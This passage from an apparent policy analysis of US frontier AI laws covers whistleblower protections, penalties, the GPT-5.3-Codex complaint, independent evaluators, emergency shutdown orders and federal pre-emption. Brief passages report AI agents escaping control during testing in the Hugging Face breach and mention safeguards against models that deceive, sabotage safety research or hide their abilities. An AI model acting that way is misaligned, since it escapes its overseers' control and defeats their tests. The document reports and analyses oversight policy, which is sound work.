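A large developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The updates would be hard to deliver to an employee who left no means of contact, so the company needs a system that lets it reply to anonymous employees. On a small safety team, managers might still guess who wrote a detailed report.

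An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose an evaluator reports in March that test results are missing and loses her job in an April reorganization. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her because the company has most of the records about its motives.

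A whistleblower who sues can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. The act sets no minimum compensation, so what she receives would depend on other laws.

Employees' reports, like incident reports, stay out of public records. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly overview. DWT's summary of New York's act lists no comparable whistleblower rules, and Rep. Trahan's office lists none in the FRONTIER Act. Employees under those acts may have to rely on general employment law.

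### How large the penalties are

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum civil penalty | Who can face it | Who enforces it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Large frontier developers | State attorney general | AGORA |
| RAISE Act as amended | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers | State attorney general | DWT; Morrison Foerster |
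| RAISE Act, registration | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information | Large frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | DWT |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced, not passed | $1 million per violation per day | All frontier developers | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Rep. Trahan's office |

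(The FRONTIER Act has a separate penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.)

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company repeats a false claim in three documents, the state could argue that this is three violations and the company that it is one. The law also does not specify whether failing to post a framework on the company's website for a month is one violation or 30. The FRONTIER Act resolves this second question by setting penalties for each day.

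Even the daily penalty is small for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, or about $4.6 million an hour. By comparison, the EU's AI Act allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum fine under SB 53 | $1 million | 0.0025 percent | 13 minutes |
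| 30 days at $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.075 percent | 6.6 hours |
| 3 percent of turnover | $1.2 billion | 3 percent | 11 days |

California would need to prove 1,200 separate violations, each warranting the maximum penalty, to reach the European figure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation would have to continue for more than three years to reach it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

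The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February. The model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at the risk level in question against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have added these safeguards before the release.

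OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. On its reading, the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

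The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The two sides agree on the cybersecurity rating but disagree about what the framework required and what the model could do. OpenAI does not appear to claim that it applied the disputed safeguards. The allegation is therefore plausible but unproven. California would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February, since OpenAI now uses a separate document to comply with SB 53.

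If OpenAI's reading was wrong but reasonable, the good-faith defense could protect its statements about compliance, but it would not excuse the missing safeguards. A court should be reluctant to accept an explanation that a company publishes only on release day, because accepting it would reward companies for writing vague promises and choosing the meaning later.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No authority appears to have taken public action on the complaint since then.

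### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

Officials have acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but have relied mainly on other laws. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm its test environment was secure and isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

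California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

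These allegations resemble the conduct that SB 53 prohibits, but Bonta led with other laws. One possible reason is that the breach fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation. Another may be that SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 could still be relevant, because a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a violation of another statute.

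The case also shows how much a state depends on information from inside a company. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, a well-placed employee could tell the state things it may not be able to get by subpoena.

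No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. The main duties under New York's and Illinois' laws have not taken effect, so neither state has an enforcement record yet.

### Whether small fines can deter

Winshell (2025) argues in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 and that the state traded away provisions on safety and liability. The fines are small compared with what a company might save by breaking the rules. Suppose a promised evaluation would cost $5 million. If the company skips it and the state has a 10 percent chance of finding out, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000. Even if the state were certain to find out, the fine would be at most $1 million, so the company would still save at least $4 million.

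Defenders of the law can argue that lying about safety has consequences beyond the fine. A court finding that a company lied could damage its reputation with customers and governments, and investors might worry that it had concealed other risks. The Midas Project's complaint put OpenAI under pressure to explain itself within days, although there is no public evidence that the complaint changed the release. These effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of their size.

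The argument from liability has more support. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, and a plaintiff can compare a company's published promises with its conduct. Bonta's lawsuit already uses OpenAI's public assurances in this way. He can seek fines of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), which are even smaller than SB 53's, but having to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more. The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm linked to its chatbot.

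A company faces any of these consequences only if someone discovers the misconduct. The Hugging Face breach became public because it had an outside victim, whereas a skipped test might leave no trace beyond the company's own files. For hidden violations, the objection that SB 53's fines are too small seems right. Stronger protection for insiders would make discovery more likely, and a cap tied to revenue would allow larger fines.

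If larger fines applied equally to every violation, including broken promises in a safety framework, companies would have another reason to promise less. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by reserving the largest fines for false statements and unreported incidents, since writing a weaker framework would not exempt a company from telling the truth or reporting incidents.

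## Outside audits and the power to stop a model

Larger fines and more whistleblowers would make lying riskier, but they would not resolve the complaint that transparency alone is too weak. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check what it publishes. It also allows a company that truthfully reports a serious danger to release the model anyway, unless the company's own safety framework forbids this.

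Anthropic now largely agrees. In June 2026, eleven months after proposing a law based on disclosure, it wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

### Why Anthropic changed its position

Anthropic's main reason is the speed of progress. A few years earlier, AI models could barely write code. In 2026, by the company's account, its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic expects the trend to continue and the risk of catastrophe to rise with it. A company that misjudges such a model could do far more harm than it would have in 2023.

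In 2025 Anthropic had argued against strict rules on the grounds that the same fast progress makes tests outdated within months. The two arguments are compatible, since fast progress makes outside checks both more valuable and harder to carry out.

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published that month keeps the disclosure duties and adds others. Developers would certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. They would protect their whole development environment against theft, including by insiders, and regularly try to break into their own systems. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, so they would not be trivial for the largest developers.

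Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to start working with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would review the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and say publicly whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. It would have to keep confidential information secret, but the developer generally could not restrict what else it published, which is a looser arrangement than some METR has worked under.

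The second part of the framework is about society's defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks and hardening widely used software. These measures would help even if a dangerous model came from a developer that no American law covers.

### The case for stopping at disclosure

Many opponents of stronger rules fear that the government will become a gatekeeper. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed something close to this in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a Department of Energy testing program before release. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

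In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." The article argues that compliance would take time and money developers could otherwise spend keeping the United States ahead.

This worry is reasonable because an official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will be blamed, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if approval takes an extra six months. Officials therefore have a reason to delay even when delay is the worse choice. A disclosure law avoids this problem by leaving the decision with the company, which knows the model best.

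The argument is much weaker against audits, since an auditor who reads a company's files after a release does not delay the release. It is also weaker against an emergency power, under which companies may release models unless the government steps in. And it relies on a company to hold back a model it finds too dangerous, even when a rival might not. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause suggests that developers doubt they can always hold back if their rivals do not.

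### Checking compliance and judging safeguards

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that five biologists will spend two days trying to get weapon instructions out of each new model. A compliance auditor would check the records to see whether they did. An evaluator of adequacy would judge whether five people and two days are enough, and whether the model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

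An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit, in which an independent auditor checks whether they are following their frameworks, but Wiener dropped the clause before the bill passed. Illinois has since adopted the idea in SB 315. Its annual audits are presumably compliance audits too, because the act otherwise largely follows the California model, in which companies set their own standard.

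The FRONTIER Act would require both types of check. Under the July House text, every large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. The auditor may see unredacted documents, question staff and inspect systems, but the developer can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

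Such an audit could reveal a skipped test but not whether the test was worth running. The bill assigns that judgment to independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that would assess the safeguards of very large developers.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What the outsider judges | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start on 1 January 2028 | Probably compliance with the safety framework | Yearly | Davis Wright Tremaine |
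| FRONTIER Act, audit | Introduced, not passed | Compliance with the safety framework | Yearly | House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Introduced, not passed | Whether safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Proposal | Whether the company's risk report is sound | Regularly | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Private draft | The developer and the risks of its models | Periodically | CNA |

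### How an IVO would work

An organization that wants to become an IVO would apply to the under secretary of commerce for AI security with a plan. The plan would describe the organization's tests and metrics, how it would keep them current and prescribe corrections, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

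The first assessment could come years after the bill becomes law. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August, but there is no deadline for granting the first license. If the under secretary granted it on 1 March 2028, existing very large developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment might not arrive until September 2029. If no IVO qualified for a license, the duty to hire one would never begin.

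Once hired, the IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. Its work would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

The IVO would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. A report delivered on 1 June would start a short exchange:

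- By 15 June, the developer tells the IVO how it has responded or will respond to the recommended corrections.
- Within seven days of that response, the IVO gives its opinion on whether this is enough.
- By 1 July, the developer sends a summary and the opinion to the under secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If the IVO later learned something that overturned its conclusion, it would have seven days to send another report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

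When an IVO determines that a model's poor safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary then considers an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

If an IVO finds the safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent risk, the bill's penalty clause does not punish the developer for leaving them unchanged, though the developer can face fines for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting its plans. The under secretary's rules might close this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, the main pressure on the company would come from the published report, which a plaintiff could quote in court after a disaster.

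An IVO can lose its license for misleading the under secretary about its plan, seriously departing from that plan, losing its independence or using obsolete methods. It also loses its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make the correction. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it finds.

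But the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". An IVO that carelessly approved a model later involved in a $2 billion cyberattack could lose its license but would owe the victims nothing. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organizations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but immunity for careless work goes further than that. A cap on damages would have kept some of the incentive to be thorough.

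### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would measure safeguards against the bill's benchmark, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison has problems, including uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe.

Suppose a model brings society benefits worth $50 billion a year. It might also help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If an IVO values each life at $10 million, the deaths would cost $10 trillion, and the model would break even at the following yearly probability:

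$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The IVO would therefore need to know whether the chance of this epidemic is above or below 1 in 200. If its experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, the IVO could not use the test to decide whether the model passes.

The result also depends on how the IVO counts benefits. If users could get $49 billion of the benefit from a rival's safer model, this one would add only $1 billion, and the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 10,000. The bill does not say whether to count the total benefit or only the additional benefit, so two IVOs that agree on the danger could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

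Even with perfect measurements, this test would allow more avoidable danger from more useful models. If the expected cost of catastrophes from the model were $5 billion a year, and a $100 million safeguard would reduce it to $1 billion, the safeguard would plainly be worth buying. But the model would pass the test without it, because its $50 billion in benefits exceeds the $5 billion in risk.

A better rule would compare the burden of each further safeguard with the harm it would be expected to prevent. That still requires estimates, but an IVO could often compare two safeguards without knowing the total risk. Anthropic's June framework does not weigh benefits. Its test is whether a model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" with its safeguards in place. "Significant" is vague, but an evaluator would not have to estimate the value of everything a general-purpose model does.

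### Who could order a model stopped

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover development, internal use and release, and could apply to all users or only some. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its output.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Once served with the order, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The order would expire no later than 45 days after it began.

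To keep the model off the market, the secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on 15 April would end on 14 July. The secretary could renew it as often as necessary, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Before a final order, the developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its most valuable product for 45 days with no other review except a hearing run by the department that issued the order. After a final order, a federal court in Washington, D.C., could overturn the decision if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

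The word "imminent" may also limit the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A secretary could argue that a model on sale today already poses such a risk, even if any attack is years away. A court might reject that reading because it would leave "imminent" with almost no meaning, but clearer drafting would avoid the dispute.

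Anthropic's June framework left open how models would be stopped. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Developers would have a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators, since obstructing them could delay the next release.

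The draft bill that Anthropic confirmed on 16 October is narrower. According to Business Today, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of one of the listed catastrophes. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a danger, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. CNA reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the June proposals. But a missing or obstructed evaluation could have been grounds for stopping releases under the June option, and under the bill it would not be enough on its own.

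| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Grounds for stopping a model | Who decides | Role of the courts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Introduced, not passed | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | No review until a final order, except of constitutional claims | House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Introduced, not passed | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Can overturn an arbitrary or unlawful order | House of Representatives |
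| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Proposal | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or significant catastrophic risk | An agency or a court | Several options, including making the agency sue | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Private draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Federal judge | A judge must order the suspension | Business Today |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the House's FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the longer discussion draft preceding the act was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, though he thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

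His comparison seems right about speed. If an evaluator found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the secretary could stop the model as soon as an official served the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay available until a judge ruled. The delay might be short, since judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, but the department would first have to persuade a judge who may know little about biology or AI.

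Neither route would work well for an open-weight model. An order binds the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of other people have already downloaded. The government would have to act before release, when evidence of danger is usually weakest.

### Whether evaluators are ready

The best practical objection to mandatory evaluation is that few people know how to do it. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". METR spent ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and covered five tasks, which is far short of a judgment on every catastrophic risk. If a law required such a judgment from evaluators who could not make it, the public might trust their approval more than it deserved.

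Anthropic proposes that governments publish standards for evaluators, fund new evaluators and perhaps license them. It also suggests starting with lighter enforcement and reconsidering as methods improve. The FRONTIER Act delays the IVO duty until a licensed organization has capacity, and requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the market is working. These precautions are sensible, but they would also postpone the checks during years when models may improve quickly.

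Compliance audits can begin sooner. An auditor needs access and some technical knowledge to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but does not need a reliable way to measure catastrophic risk. Illinois' decision to start with audits therefore looks sound, even though they cannot fix a weak safety framework.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A company that can choose its evaluator may look for the least demanding one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

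The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose among licensed IVOs and does not bar them from replacing one after a harsh report. It relies on the threat that IVOs could lose their licenses, and on the under secretary's power to order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Both would discourage obvious leniency, but they would do less about an IVO that consistently gave companies the benefit of the doubt, because a catastrophe might never occur to prove it wrong.

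Payment creates a similar problem. The bill forbids developers and compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's results. Anthropic's October draft has a similar rule on payment. But an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the contract renewed. If an IVO had three clients of equal size, losing one would cost it a third of its income, and it might not find another because there are so few very large developers.

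The bill leaves most of the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the under secretary. Its ban on results-based payment does not expressly cover IVOs, which is odd because their judgments matter more than the auditors'.

Anthropic's June framework had a better solution, in which a common industry fund or government money could pay for evaluations so that no evaluator depended on a particular client. Combined with random assignment, this would remove most of the incentive to please a developer. The October draft, as CNA describes it, lets laboratories pay their evaluators. Anthropic may have thought that version more likely to pass, but it drops one of the strongest protections the company had proposed.

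### Government overreach

Officials could also use a power to stop dangerous models to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, CNA notes, and in June the company shut off two models because of US export controls. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

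American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draws a different lesson from the same episode. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its users rather than risk breaking the rules, and the think tank attributes this to the lack of a clear law on managing advanced AI. On this view, a statute would give companies more protection than they have now, because officials already have other ways to stop a model.

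The FRONTIER Act is meant to provide that protection by making emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must give reasons, notify Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger has passed. However, officials are limited to emergency orders only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's stated grounds. An official who cited foreign access or trade policy instead could argue that the limit did not apply, so the bill might not have prevented the restrictions in June.

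Anthropic's draft is stricter, because no official could suspend a model without a judge's approval and no other agency could suspend one at all. The June framework offered two other safeguards. An agency could act only on specified violations, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. The equal-treatment rule would make it easier for a company to show that officials had singled it out.

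A judge can protect a company from a hostile administration but cannot make an administration that favors the company act against it. Under both bills, the Commerce Department could choose to do nothing even if an evaluator reported an imminent danger. The June framework doesn't solve this problem either, although publishing the evaluator's review would at least let voters and Congress see what officials had ignored.

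The June framework includes a good compromise between speed and judicial control. The government could impose a temporary restriction when a catastrophe was imminent, and the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period were a week or two instead of the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, officials could still respond to an emergency overnight, and a company that had done nothing wrong would not be restricted for long.

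## States, Congress and the courts

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official stop a model, but all American frontier AI laws enacted so far are state laws. If Congress passes a federal law, it will therefore have to decide whether that law displaces the state ones, which is called pre-emption. There are two main ways to do this. A federal ceiling bars states from demanding more than the federal law does, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules and lets states add stricter ones.

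If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a state could still require reports within 24 hours under a federal floor, but not under a federal ceiling. The choice also affects how much harm a badly drafted federal law can do. If the law left mitigations out of the topics a safety framework must cover, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does, a floor would let states add them. Under a ceiling, developers nationwide would be free of that duty until federal lawmakers or officials corrected the mistake.

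### New York moves toward California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that lawmakers amend it the following year. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the act's duties with California's, so summaries from before that date describe a law that no longer exists. According to Cooley, the main changes were these:

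| Provision | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended (takes effect on 1 January 2027) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Yearly outside audit of compliance | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
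| Special protection for whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and corporate officers | None | Safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required | Required |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Required | Required |
| Registration and fees | Not required | Required | Not required |

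New York gave up the two provisions that went furthest beyond disclosure, the ban on dangerous releases and the audit. In return it gained reports on each model, a lower casualty threshold and a regulator that can make rules. The act also lost its whistleblower section, whereas SB 53 protects at least some employees.

Some differences remain besides the fines and the shorter deadline for incident reports. In New York, a large developer must file a statement that identifies certain of its owners, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. Davis Polk (2026) notes that members of the public may also report incidents, though the office can decide not to review these reports. The firm also points out that New York can penalize a large developer for lying about whether it follows its safety framework, but that the act provides no penalty for lying about the catastrophic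 risk itself.

Hochul raised concerns about the original text in her approval memo. She signed the bill eight days after President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, but the timing does not show that the order caused the changes. The changes made New York's law weaker, but a developer can now use largely the same documents in both states, which counts against the claim that state laws must conflict.

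### Utah's bill

A similar bill failed in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill, HB 286, by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia. HB 286 used California's compute and revenue thresholds. It would have required safety plans, required incident reports within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required large developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably access.

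On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had unanimously supported the bill, but it died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

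The letter probably mattered, since it came from a president of the legislators' own party, although bills often die in a second chamber for other reasons. Fiefia still defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 percent of the vote. The episode shows that the federal government can discourage a state law without pre-empting it, at least where state legislators want to stay on good terms with the president.

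### Pre-emption without a federal statute

Congress first considered overriding state AI laws without replacing them, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lose access to part of a federal broadband grant program.

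A president can direct federal lawyers but cannot repeal a state's statute. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued this against each of the administration's moves. In the latest move, in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory appears to have produced a court ruling yet.

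In its framework of 20 March 2026, the administration also asked Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard". It called on Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years, with development meaning what a developer does before deployment. The federal duties on transparency and independent verification would also have expired after three years. If Congress had not acted by then, states could have passed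 new laws, but no frontier law would have been in force until they did.

An explanatory document from Trahan's office called this treatment of the California, New York and Illinois laws "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish this from pre-emption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge other state measures.

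The sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it rests on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

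The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they took effect before the federal act. But section 9 also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

If that is right, the bill could leave a gap in protection. Section 9 has no delayed start, while existing large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose its power to enforce safety frameworks that day, and no federal duty to have one would apply until 1 March 2028. A clause keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began would prevent this gap.

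The clause is also broader than the federal duties in some places. It covers developers of any AI model, and its category of incident reporting includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a state required chatbot companies to report cases in which an adult user died after the chatbot's safeguards failed, a company could argue that section 9 bars the rule, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require a report of such a death. The state could reply that it was regulating how the company deploys its chatbot, which the bill permits in some circumstances, and a court would have to decide.

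Fiefia objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That objection applies more strongly to section 9, which never expires.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill to override state AI laws. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. As described, this duty would be stronger than any in SB 53, but nobody had published a text by mid-September, so we cannot judge how strong it would be in practice or how many state laws the bill would displace.

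| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on state AI laws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill | Senate vote on 1 July 2025 | Rejected | Ten-year freeze | Broadband Breakfast |
| Executive Order 14365 | 11 December 2025 | Signed; not a statute | Lawsuits and loss of some grants | Broadband Breakfast |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Three-year ceiling on rules for development | DLA Piper |
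| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | 23 July 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Permanent ceiling in three areas | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September 2026 | Unpublished when reported | Override, extent unknown | Stan |
| Trahan's outline | 19 November 2026 | Outline; no bill text by 29 November | Floor | Broadband Breakfast |

### Trahan's floor and the November elections

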